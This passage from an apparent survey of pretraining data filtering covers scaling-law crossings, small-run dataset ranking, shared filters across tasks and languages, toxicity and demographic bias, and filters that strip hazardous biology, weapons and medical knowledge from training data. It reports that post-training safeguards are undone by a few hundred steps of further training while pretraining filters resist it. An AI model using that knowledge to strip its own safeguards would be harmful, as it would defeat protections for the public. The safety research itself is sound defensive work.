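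That combination makes curves cross. Take two invented datasets whose data terms are 1,000/D^0.25 and 100/D^0.15. At 1 billion tokens the terms are 5.6 and 4.5, so the second dataset is better. At 10 billion they are equal, and at 1 trillion they are 1.0 and 1.6, so the first is better. Ardalani and colleagues found frequent crossings like this and concluded that small experiments can mislead researchers about which filter will work best in a large run.

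The ranking also depends on which resource is scarce. When the model has to stay small but text is plentiful, the remaining loss comes mainly from A/N^α. When text is scarce and the model can be large, B/D^β matters more. A filter can be the best for one term and mediocre for the other, so developers with equal compute could prefer different filters.

The crossings at very large scales are weak evidence, though. The models trained on filtered data had at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, while some of the published curves extend to 10²⁷, half a million times more compute. The fitted values of E, the loss floor, lie between 0.05 and 0.50 for five of the filtered datasets, although the fits started from a value of 1.8 taken from earlier work. A floor of 0.05 would mean that an ideal model gives the correct next token a typical probability of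 95%, which is hard to believe of web text. If the floor is wrong, the exponents and the crossings at large scales probably are too.

### Choosing data with small trial runs

A developer who can't train a full-size model to test every candidate filter has to rely on small models. How well these predict the best data for a large model also affects whether models of different sizes can share a filter. If the filters rank the same at every scale, one filter can be the best for all model sizes.

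In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. The datasets included several well-known corpora and versions of them with different quality filters and cutoffs. For about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, the one that gave the better 150-million-parameter model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. Each 150-million-parameter run used roughly 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter run.

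Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to models of several sizes and extrapolating. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. This result counts against the advice of Ardalani and colleagues, who recommend such curves over small-scale rankings. In principle, only a curve can predict that one dataset will overtake another as scale grows, but errors in the fits seem to cancel out this advantage, at least for runs of up to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the largest in the experiments.

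Some of the 60 wrong pairs are probably near-ties. When the team repeated a 1-billion-parameter run with a different random seed, scores for some datasets had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. Magnusson and colleagues often saw trends cross, but write that true crossings are hard to tell from this noise. Small models predicted some benchmarks better when the team measured the probability the models assigned to the right answer instead of counting right answers. With this change, small models predicted the order of datasets on two programming tests with about 80% accuracy, up from nearly unpredictable.

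Nait Saada and colleagues ran a different small-scale test. They call dataset A better conditioned than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text better than a model trained on B does. They made several versions of a web dataset by shuffling the tokens in a growing share of its documents. The cleaner versions were mostly better conditioned, and the pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, although the advantage narrowed with longer training.

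A quality classifier's scores gave no such order. Models trained on documents with average scores predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on the bottom 30% itself, and the same was true of the top 5%. Small runs may therefore be reliable for detecting plainly damaged text but less reliable for choosing a cutoff in a classifier's ranking.

### What the wrong cutoff costs

A provider that knew every model's best cutoff exactly still couldn't tell how much accuracy the models would lose by sharing one filter. Two models with very different best cutoffs may lose almost none if accuracy changes slowly around each best value.

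On DCLM-RefinedWeb, for instance, the best share of data to keep is 3.8% for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs and 10% for 10²³ FLOPs. A compromise of 6.1% is too loose for the smaller run and too strict for the larger one, by a factor of 1.6 in each case. This puts it halfway between the two best shares on a logarithmic scale. Near a smooth peak, accuracy falls roughly with the square of the distance from the peak, so each model would lose about a quarter of the accuracy it would lose with the other's cutoff. The number of points lost depends on how sharp the peak is.

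Neither Mizrahi and colleagues nor Ardalani and colleagues report this loss of accuracy. But Mizrahi's team publishes the parameters of its curves, from which one can calculate accuracy under each cutoff. The results below are for models trained on Nemotron-CC and tested on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. They assume 11 training tokens per parameter, the middle of the range that Mizrahi's team found compute-optimal.

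| Training compute | Top 3% | Top 10% | Top 30% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 66.9% | 62.9% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 76.2% | 73.5% | 69.3% | 62.9% |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 81.5% | 79.9% | 77.1% | 72.8% |
| 10²² FLOPs | 84.6% | 83.5% | 81.7% | 79.6% |

The curves are accurate to about one percentage point. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, they give 82.5% with the top 10% of the pool and 77.8% with the whole pool. The team measured 83.4% and 78.8%.

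Of the cutoffs in the table, the top 3% gives the best score on this benchmark at all four training budgets, so the models could share it without loss. If the provider shared the top 10% instead, the model with 10²⁰ FLOPs would lose 2.7 points and the one with 10²² FLOPs would lose 1.1, though a 1.1-point loss is within the error in the curves.

The loss looks smaller for the larger model partly because its accuracy is closer to the maximum, but it doesn't shrink when measured in compute. Trained on the top 3%, the smaller model could match the 73.5% it reaches with the looser filter using about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the larger one could match its 83.5% using about 3.8 × 10²¹. In both cases, that is less than half of the training budget. LARP doesn't specify how to convert a difference in risk into a loss, and here that choice determines whether the loss falls as budgets grow.

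Mizrahi and colleagues directly measured the effect of a much larger mistake, using no quality filter at all. They trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens and again on 1.4 trillion. The table shows how much lower the model's average score on the ten benchmarks was when it was trained on the whole pool than when it was trained on the top 10%.

| Pool | Loss after 140 billion tokens | Loss after 1.4 trillion tokens |
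|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |

Repeated runs at the shorter length had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains 630 billion tokens, so the longer run went through it more than twice, but it still did better than the run on the whole pool. The filter therefore helps at both training lengths, though less in the longer run.

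The penalty on the ten-benchmark average should be smaller when the two cutoffs are closer together, and it is zero at the budget where their ranking reverses. Even for close cutoffs it can be noticeable, as it was when Li and colleagues kept 20% of documents instead of 10%.

The ten-benchmark average favours the top 10% of Nemotron-CC at about 10²² FLOPs, even though ARC-Easy still favours the top 3%, so some of the other nine benchmarks must benefit from a looser filter. Mizrahi and colleagues found that a model trained on the top 10% needed only about a tenth of the compute to match the ARC-Easy accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it needed more than half as much compute. They suggest that a few documents contain most of the facts needed for a knowledge test, whereas a model can learn how pronouns work from almost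 any text. The best cutoff for a given budget therefore depends on what the model is for.

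## Models built for different tasks and languages

Which documents count as good depends on the model's purpose. Huber's model has only a single distribution P to learn about, so it can't describe several models with different purposes at once.

One can still write a separate mixture for each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool is 30% English prose, 5% French prose and 2% code, and the rest is junk or in other languages. For an English model, P is the English prose and the contamination rate ε is 0.70. For a French model ε is 0.95, and for a code model it is 0.98. Because these targets don't overlap, their shares add up to at most 1, so at most one of the models can have an ε below one half.

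Even English may not make up a majority of the text on the real web. Only 28.2% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample of Common Crawl passed the English rule. DCLM-Baseline discards 98% of the pool. If all of that counted as contamination, ε would be 0.98, far above the breakdown point of one half. Such filters can still work because the developer supplies a reference set, a small collection of trusted documents.

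### Learning from mostly bad data

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) developed a theory for datasets in which only a fraction α of the data is good, where α (1 − ε in Huber's notation) can be far below one half. They assume nothing about the rest, so several groups of points may each look like the good data.

In list-decodable learning, the learner may return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. If the data form two equal groups with distant centres, a list of two is enough. If α, the fraction of good data, is 0.02, the list may need about 50 entries, because 50 separate groups could each make up 2% of the data. The list can stay short because bad data either resemble the good data and shift the estimate only a little, or look very different and form a group of their own.

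In semi-verified learning, the learner also has a few points verified to come from the distribution of interest and can use them to pick the right entry from the list. The number of verified points needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list, so a handful may be enough for 50 entries.

This theory suits a pool with many users. Charikar and colleagues apply it to mixtures by treating any one component as the real data and all the others as fake. The French prose in the earlier example is real data for one developer and contamination for another, and each developer can supply a few verified texts to identify which data is real for them.

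The guarantees are loose, however. For α of one half or less, the error in an estimated mean is of order σ/√α, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the good data in every direction. At α = 0.02 that is about 7σ. Averaging only k verified points gives an error of about σ√(d/k) in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, the untrusted data help only if k is below αd, which is about 15 points in 768 dimensions. *DataComp-LM*'s 200,000 reference documents would be more than enough to estimate such a mean without the untrusted data, though they are far too few to train a language model with billions of parameters. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes the large errors of semi-verified learners to the inaccurate lists earlier algorithms produced, and studies the limits on producing more accurate ones.

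A quality classifier lacks even these guarantees, because it ranks documents instead of choosing between estimates, and its reference set is rarely a sample of the distribution that the model should learn. The positive examples for DCLM-Baseline, for instance, are instruction answers and Reddit explanations, but a language model should be able to write other kinds of text too.

### What a reference set selects

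Nait Saada and colleagues point out that an ideal quality classifier ranks documents by how common they are in the reference set divided by how common they are in the pool, so the top-ranked pages aren't necessarily those most like the reference set. Suppose encyclopedia-style pages make up 40% of the reference set and 20% of the pool, a ratio of 2, while worked exam answers make up 10% of the reference set and 1% of the pool, a ratio of 10. The classifier ranks the exam answers higher, although the reference set contains four times as many encyclopedia pages.

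The team trained models of 350 million parameters on text selected with different reference sets. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But under the strictest cutoffs, the models predicted OpenOrca itself worse than a model trained on the whole unfiltered pool did.

To find out why, the team split another reference set, KnowledgePile, into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering made models better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which looked more like ordinary web text. The classifier had in effect filtered its own reference set, and the top tenth it favored was also closer to the benchmark questions.

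For comparison, Nait Saada and colleagues used CRISP, which resamples the pool to match the reference set as a whole. With OpenOrca as the reference, CRISP produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on ARC-Easy. When the reference set was ARC-Easy questions, CRISP did better on ARC-Easy too. Matching a reference set closely therefore helps when the set represents the task well.

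These results give some reason to expect that general-purpose models would lose little by sharing a filter. If classifiers mostly remove text that is common on the web and rare in good collections, then classifiers with different reference sets should discard much of the same material. The argument is weaker for specialised models. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, ARC-Easy accuracy fell when the cutoff became too strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialised. The team didn't train models for different purposes, each with its own filter, so its results don't measure how much such models would lose by sharing one.

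### Filters aimed at one benchmark

Mizrahi and colleagues came much closer to measuring it with BETR, the filter behind the cutoff formulas in the previous section. BETR uses the training questions of chosen benchmarks as its reference set. It converts these questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other. It then ranks all the sampled documents by their similarity to each question, and a document's score is its best rank for any question. To reach the top tenth, a document has to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one of the more than 14,000 questions. A fastText classifier is then trained to recognise this top tenth and used to score the whole pool.

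Mizrahi and colleagues made eleven filters in this way, one for each of ten standard benchmarks and one for all ten jointly. Each filter kept the top 10% of the tokens in DCLM-RefinedWeb. They then trained a separate model of about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens from each filtered set. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of these models on four of the benchmarks, and their average over all ten.

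| Filter aimed at | TriviaQA (trivia) | MMLU (exam questions) | WinoGrande (pronouns) | PIQA (everyday physics) | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 42.2 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 58.7 |
| MMLU | 25.3 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 56.9 |
| WinoGrande | 21.7 | 27.7 | 72.2 | 81.1 | 54.6 |
| PIQA | 17.3 | 27.0 | 66.8 | 82.6 | 53.5 |
| All ten jointly | 40.4 | 48.9 | 71.0 | 81.3 | 62.3 |

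The specialists improved on their own benchmarks but often did much worse on others. The models trained for pronouns and everyday physics scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions. Five of the ten specialists had a lower average score than a model trained on the pool without a quality filter, which averaged 56.0%.

The specialist did better than the model trained with the joint filter on every benchmark. The difference, calculated from the full results, averaged 2.7 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 8.4 on TriviaQA. In relative terms, sharing the joint filter raised the error rate by an average of 7.7%, compared with about 1% to 3% in LARP's tests with images and census records.

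This estimate avoids the bias towards per-model filters in LARP's experiments, because the target alone determined the specialist's filter, and chance could have favoured the joint filter on some benchmarks. But every filter kept 10% of the tokens, and a specialist with its own cutoff might have gained more. There may also be a better shared filter than the joint one, in which case the true loss from sharing a filter would be smaller than estimated.

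Accuracy also depends on how a joint filter combines its targets. In a similar test, scoring documents by their best match to any question gave an average accuracy of 62.2%, while scoring them by their average relevance to all questions gave 58.2%. A provider who serves several purposes should therefore collect text that closely matches each one, rather than text that is moderately relevant to all of them.

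### Ten familiar benchmarks and 39 others

A provider rarely knows every use in advance. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore used another filter to target 39 benchmarks outside the standard ten, and compared models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Filter | Average on the ten standard benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, aimed at the standard ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
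| DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Suppose one developer cares about the standard ten and another about the other 39. The second developer loses 2.2 points if both use the first's filter, and the first loses 1.5 if both use the second's. Both losses are small compared with the 27 points that a trivia model would lose with the filter for pronouns. Broad sets overlap in what they need, so a filter built for one remains fairly good for another.

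Using a broader set of targets seems in itself to help with unfamiliar tasks. When the team added the 39 benchmarks to the filter's targets one by one, accuracy on the standard ten hardly changed through the fifth addition but rose steadily afterwards. Narrow collections of documents made worse targets. A filter aimed at text like that on GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave an average of 52.3%, below the 56.0% without a filter. Because the standard ten include no programming test, this result measures the loss for a general-purpose model but doesn't show how much a code model would gain from the filter.

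The overlap between two filtered corpora was a poor predictor of how much the resulting models' performance differed. The selections made by DCLM-Baseline's classifier and the filter for the 39 benchmarks overlapped by only 32%, yet the resulting models had nearly the same scores. The two BETR filters' selections overlapped by 47%, but their models had clearly different strengths. A provider therefore has to train models on both selections to find out whether one can replace the other.

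### When related tasks should pool their data

Developers with different targets can still learn from each other's data. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) prove limits on how much this helps when some of the data are bad. They consider K tasks with n observations each. An adversary may replace all the data in up to a fraction ε of the tasks, and the remaining clean tasks have related but different targets.

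When each task is to estimate a mean in d dimensions, the worst-case error for a clean task k is, up to a constant, at least the smaller of

- √(d/(nK)) + √ε × h + h_k + ε/√n
- √(d/n)

Here h_k is the distance between the task's target and the average target, and h is a typical distance over all tasks. In the first expression, pooling reduces the sampling error by a factor of √K but adds error from bad tasks and from the differences between good ones. The second expression is the error the task would have using only its own data.

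With 100 tasks of 40,000 observations each in 400 dimensions, ε = 0.1 and h = 0.05, a task on its own has an error of about 0.1. With pooling, the bound is about 0.026 + h_k. Pooling can therefore roughly halve the error for a task 0.02 from the average, but it doesn't help a task 0.2 away. Tian and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors under a broad range of conditions.

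They prove that a simpler approach can do much worse. It gives each task's dataset a score, discards the datasets on the wrong side of a cutoff and averages the rest. In the worst case, its error from contamination is of order ε√(d/n) instead of ε/√n, or 20 times as large in 400 dimensions. A pretraining filter has the same structure, with documents in place of datasets. But this theorem requires at least as many dimensions as datasets, so it doesn't apply directly to billions of documents with embeddings of a few hundred numbers.

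The general bounds also assume that fewer than half of the tasks are bad and that each dataset's task is known. An unsorted crawl meets neither condition for a model with a narrow purpose. Web text that a provider has already sorted by language comes closer to meeting both.

### One quality rule for several languages

Some filter rules can't work across languages. For instance, the common-word rule would delete almost every page in Turkish. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that adapts automatically to each language and the corpus it produced, which covers 1,868 combinations of language and script.

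The provider of a shared corpus can apply French rules to French pages and Chinese rules to Chinese pages, so it doesn't have to compromise between them. It can then publish the results together and let each developer take the languages they need. In LARP's terms this is still one shared filter, because a filter may treat different documents differently. Fitting a rule to each language is the difficult part, especially where good reference texts are scarce.

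Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a separate quality classifier for each language so that the biases of one wouldn't affect another. They tested this on Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. In the main comparison, the filters kept 10% of the documents in the first three languages but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, because the team wanted about 70 billion tokens of each. A 10% cutoff would have left only about 11 billion tokens of Danish. With filtered data, models of 1 billion parameters matched the unfiltered baseline's MMLU score after as little as 15% of the training tokens. Because the baseline used no quality classifier, this result shows the value of filtering but not what a language loses by sharing a classifier with others.

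Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, compared a shared classifier with separate ones. Both kinds use embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers. The team then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens for each combination of language and classifier. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The classifiers kept 10% of the text, except in Arabic, where they kept 56%.

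| Language | No quality classifier | Classifier for this language only | Classifier for many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Spanish | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| French | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Arabic | – | 37.1 | 37.6 |

The shared classifier did better in three languages and slightly worse in French, so sharing it appears not to reduce accuracy overall and may even improve it. However, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Changing only the random sample used to train the classifier shifted average accuracy by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 in French. The shared classifier also had a larger and more varied reference set, which may explain some of its advantage. A fair test would give both classifiers the same kinds of reference text.

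French did gain from its own cutoff. Keeping 15% of the text instead of 10% raised the shared classifier's result from 40.6% to 42.1%. Turki and colleagues report that pooling improved French by 1.2 points, but they compared the shared classifier at 15% with the French one at 10%. They didn't test the French classifier at 15%, so the gain may come entirely from the cutoff. In Arabic, keeping only 10% of the text meant repeating it ten times, and keeping 20% meant repeating it five times. Both did slightly worse than keeping 56%.

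A classifier can work in a language it was not trained on. Training a model on French text selected by a classifier that was trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic gave an accuracy of 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for text selected by the French classifier. This difference is also within the range of chance, but the close scores suggest that the two classifiers select for similar features. Turki and colleagues caution that these features may be formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles or of questions and answers, rather than deeper quality.

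Tian and colleagues' bounds suggest that pooling should help most where a language has too few examples of its own. All four languages in this test have large amounts of text, so it leaves out the languages that might gain the most. For some of those, the choice of classifier may hardly matter, because the *FineWeb2* data for many of the smallest languages is almost entirely text related to the Bible or Wikipedia, which leaves little to choose from.

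### Toxic text and later training

Developers also remove text that might teach a model to write insults, hate speech or instructions for making weapons. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that filtering out toxic text makes a model less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. A company that builds a chatbot may therefore want a different filter from one that builds a tool for moderating forums. The team also found that later fine-tuning reduces the effects of such choices but doesn't eliminate them.

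More recent experiments suggest that even a chatbot may benefit from some toxic text in pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

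They then tried four ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Two others trained the models further, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The last was steering, which finds directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text and shifts the activity away from toxicity as the model writes. The table shows average toxicity for one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

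| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean text before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Its internal activity separated toxic from harmless text more clearly, which probably made toxicity easier to suppress without affecting anything else.

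Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan posts. But that model was still less toxic at a similar loss. Under medium steering, it had a toxicity of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85 on ordinary web text, while the clean model under strong steering had a toxicity of 19.8 and a loss of 2.88. Toxicity after steering rose again when the share of 4chan posts exceeded 10%.

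These results can be used to estimate how much toxicity is added when two developers share a corpus. Suppose one developer uses the pretrained model as it is and the other applies DPO. If both use the clean corpus, the second developer's model is 11.4 points more toxic than it would be with the corpus that includes 4chan posts. If both use the corpus with 4chan posts, the first developer's model is 8.1 points more toxic than it would be with the clean corpus. Averaged over the two developers, the added toxicity is 4.1 points with the 4chan posts and 5.7 without them. But LARP's rule of minimizing the worst-case risk would select the clean corpus, because the more toxic of the two models scores 41.4 with the clean corpus and 49.5 with the other.

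However, Li, Chen and colleagues added toxic text to a clean corpus rather than comparing two filters on the same pool. An ordinary crawl probably contains far less than 10% toxic text, so a filter that keeps toxic pages may not produce a mixture close to theirs.

### Whom the filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026), Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often common filters remove mentions of different groups of people from English web text. They counted people mentioned in the text rather than the text's writers because they could look up the gender and origin of well-known people in Wikidata, a public database. Each of their five samples from Common Crawl had about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions. The table shows the share of mentions that four of their seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain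 minorities in Western countries.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

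Both toxicity filters in the table removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, partly because they removed pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A provider may want some of this text removed, but a word list can't distinguish pornography from a news report or a page on sexual health.

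The evidence on writers is more limited. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Lucy and colleagues, which found that filters meant to select English can exclude text by people who write in non-standard varieties of it. A model meant for those people would lose some of its target text, but neither study trained models to measure how much worse it would be.

The two quality classifiers removed men at higher rates than women, and they did little to reduce toxicity. The classifier that used Reddit links as its reference removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those the toxicity filters had flagged, so the toxic share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter. A provider who wants less toxic text therefore can't rely on a quality filter.

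## Filters that remove dangerous knowledge

A company building a research assistant for virologists would want its model to learn from an accurate, well-written laboratory protocol for growing a virus, but a company offering a chatbot to the public might not. In Huber's terms, the protocol belongs to P for the virologists' model and to Q for the chatbot. Contamination here means text that gives a model an unwanted capability, not text that causes errors, so a filter succeeds when it makes the model worse at one particular subject.

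### A word list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for hazardous biology and tested it by training several models from scratch. They targeted the knowledge needed to answer WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and gene editing. Experts wrote these questions as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document in the corpus for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. The rest go to the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples to tell hazardous text from ordinary biology and other writing.

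The team tried two versions. In the main phase of training, both removed everything the word list caught. They differed only in a shorter final phase, which used more instructive and specialised text.

| | Main phase, 500 billion tokens | Final phase, 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Word list only, removes 8.42% of documents | Word list only, removes 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Word list only, removes 8.42% | Word list and classifier, removes 4.96% |

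In the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had caught. If the classifier is right, the word list removes almost one harmless document for every hazardous one. Then t, the share of removed data that is bad in LARP's two-part bound, is about 0.53. Most of the harmless documents are probably ordinary biology and medicine.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The corpus was a deduplicated version of the DataComp-LM data, so the safety filter was applied to text already filtered for quality. The filtered models trained on a little repeated text to reach the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one.

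### What the filtered models lost

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model doesn't see the options side by side, and the option it gives the highest probability is taken as its answer.

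The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking alters a model after pretraining so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity.

The team saw no overall decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. It also tested high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because those questions overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The general benchmarks therefore don't cover the two subjects in which filtering would probably hurt legitimate users most.

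The filter's main advantage is that its effect lasts through further training. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, and safeguards added after pretraining have typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

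O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment. They expect the lack of good training text to be a greater obstacle, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. A filter also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant scientific abstract well when it was in the prompt.

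The team also had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors in them, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that biology-related text helped the models exploit clues in the questions. So false text can still be informative, as shuffled web pages were for Mohri and colleagues' larger models.

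These results seem to conflict with the finding that some toxic text in pretraining can make a chatbot easier to keep polite. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency to insult people doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filters work better against dangerous facts than against bad behaviour.

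### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared classifiers on documents they had a language model write. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

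Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team tried the small model alone and in a two-step filter with Sonnet.

The two-step filter failed, and a model trained on its output did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained on all the data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that the failure arose because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents they had used to compare the classifiers. A provider therefore has to train models on the filtered data to judge a safety filter, because the classifier's accuracy alone isn't enough.

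With the small classifier, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. General knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology showed no significant decline. Mathematics scores rose at some cutoffs and fell at others. Cutoffs that were too strict mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology.

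Both teams compensated for the lost volume. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text, and Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both corpora had the same number of examples. A provider with a fixed pool can't always find new examples to replace the ones it removes. In the two-part bound, losing 8.42% of the data raises the part of the error that depends on volume by about 4.5%. The loss of volume has no effect on a model that never uses the whole corpus.

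### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter discards the harmless parts of a flagged page and keeps the hazardous parts of a page that passes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They aimed to produce models that lacked medical knowledge but retained knowledge of biology.

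In the corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If flagged documents are of average length, removing them discards non-medical text amounting to 9% of the corpus. It also leaves some medical text in more than half of all documents.

Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They chose about 600 features related to medicine and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

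The experiments tested two ways of dropping the marked tokens. With loss masking, a medical token stays in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

In experments on models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the token filter reduced biology performance less than the document filter did. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with either kind of filter scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score but did not affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

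### How the effect changes with model size

Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured each filter's effect by estimating how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. The table shows their results for the largest models. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, so model size grows with the square root of compute.

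| Filter applied to the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Reduction in effective compute on medicine | Unfiltered model with about the same medical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | about 30 times | 330 million parameters |
| Tokens, with removal | more than 7,000 times | 22 million parameters |

Both reductions grew with model size. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but their predictions improved more slowly with size than those of unfiltered models. A shared filter therefore doesn't limit all models to the same level of knowledge.

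When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made an accurate filter much less effective, but it did little further harm to a filter that was already poor. This resembles the two-part bound, in which removing the last bad documents helps more than removing the first.

A provider with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a stricter cutoff, which catches more of the unwanted text but also removes more harmless text. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the larger ones came closer to being ignorant of medicine while performing well on other subjects. Rathi and Radford attribute this to a large model's ability to learn the wanted subjects from whatever text remains. An over-broad filter may therefore harm a small model more than a large one, although stricter filtering made models of every size somewhat worse at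 the subjects they were meant to retain.

The protection may not keep growing with scale. Larger filtered models needed less further training on medical text, relative to their pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from search results. Their largest model is about 1/1,500 the size of the biggest open-weight models of 2026.

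### Kimi K3.1 Pro

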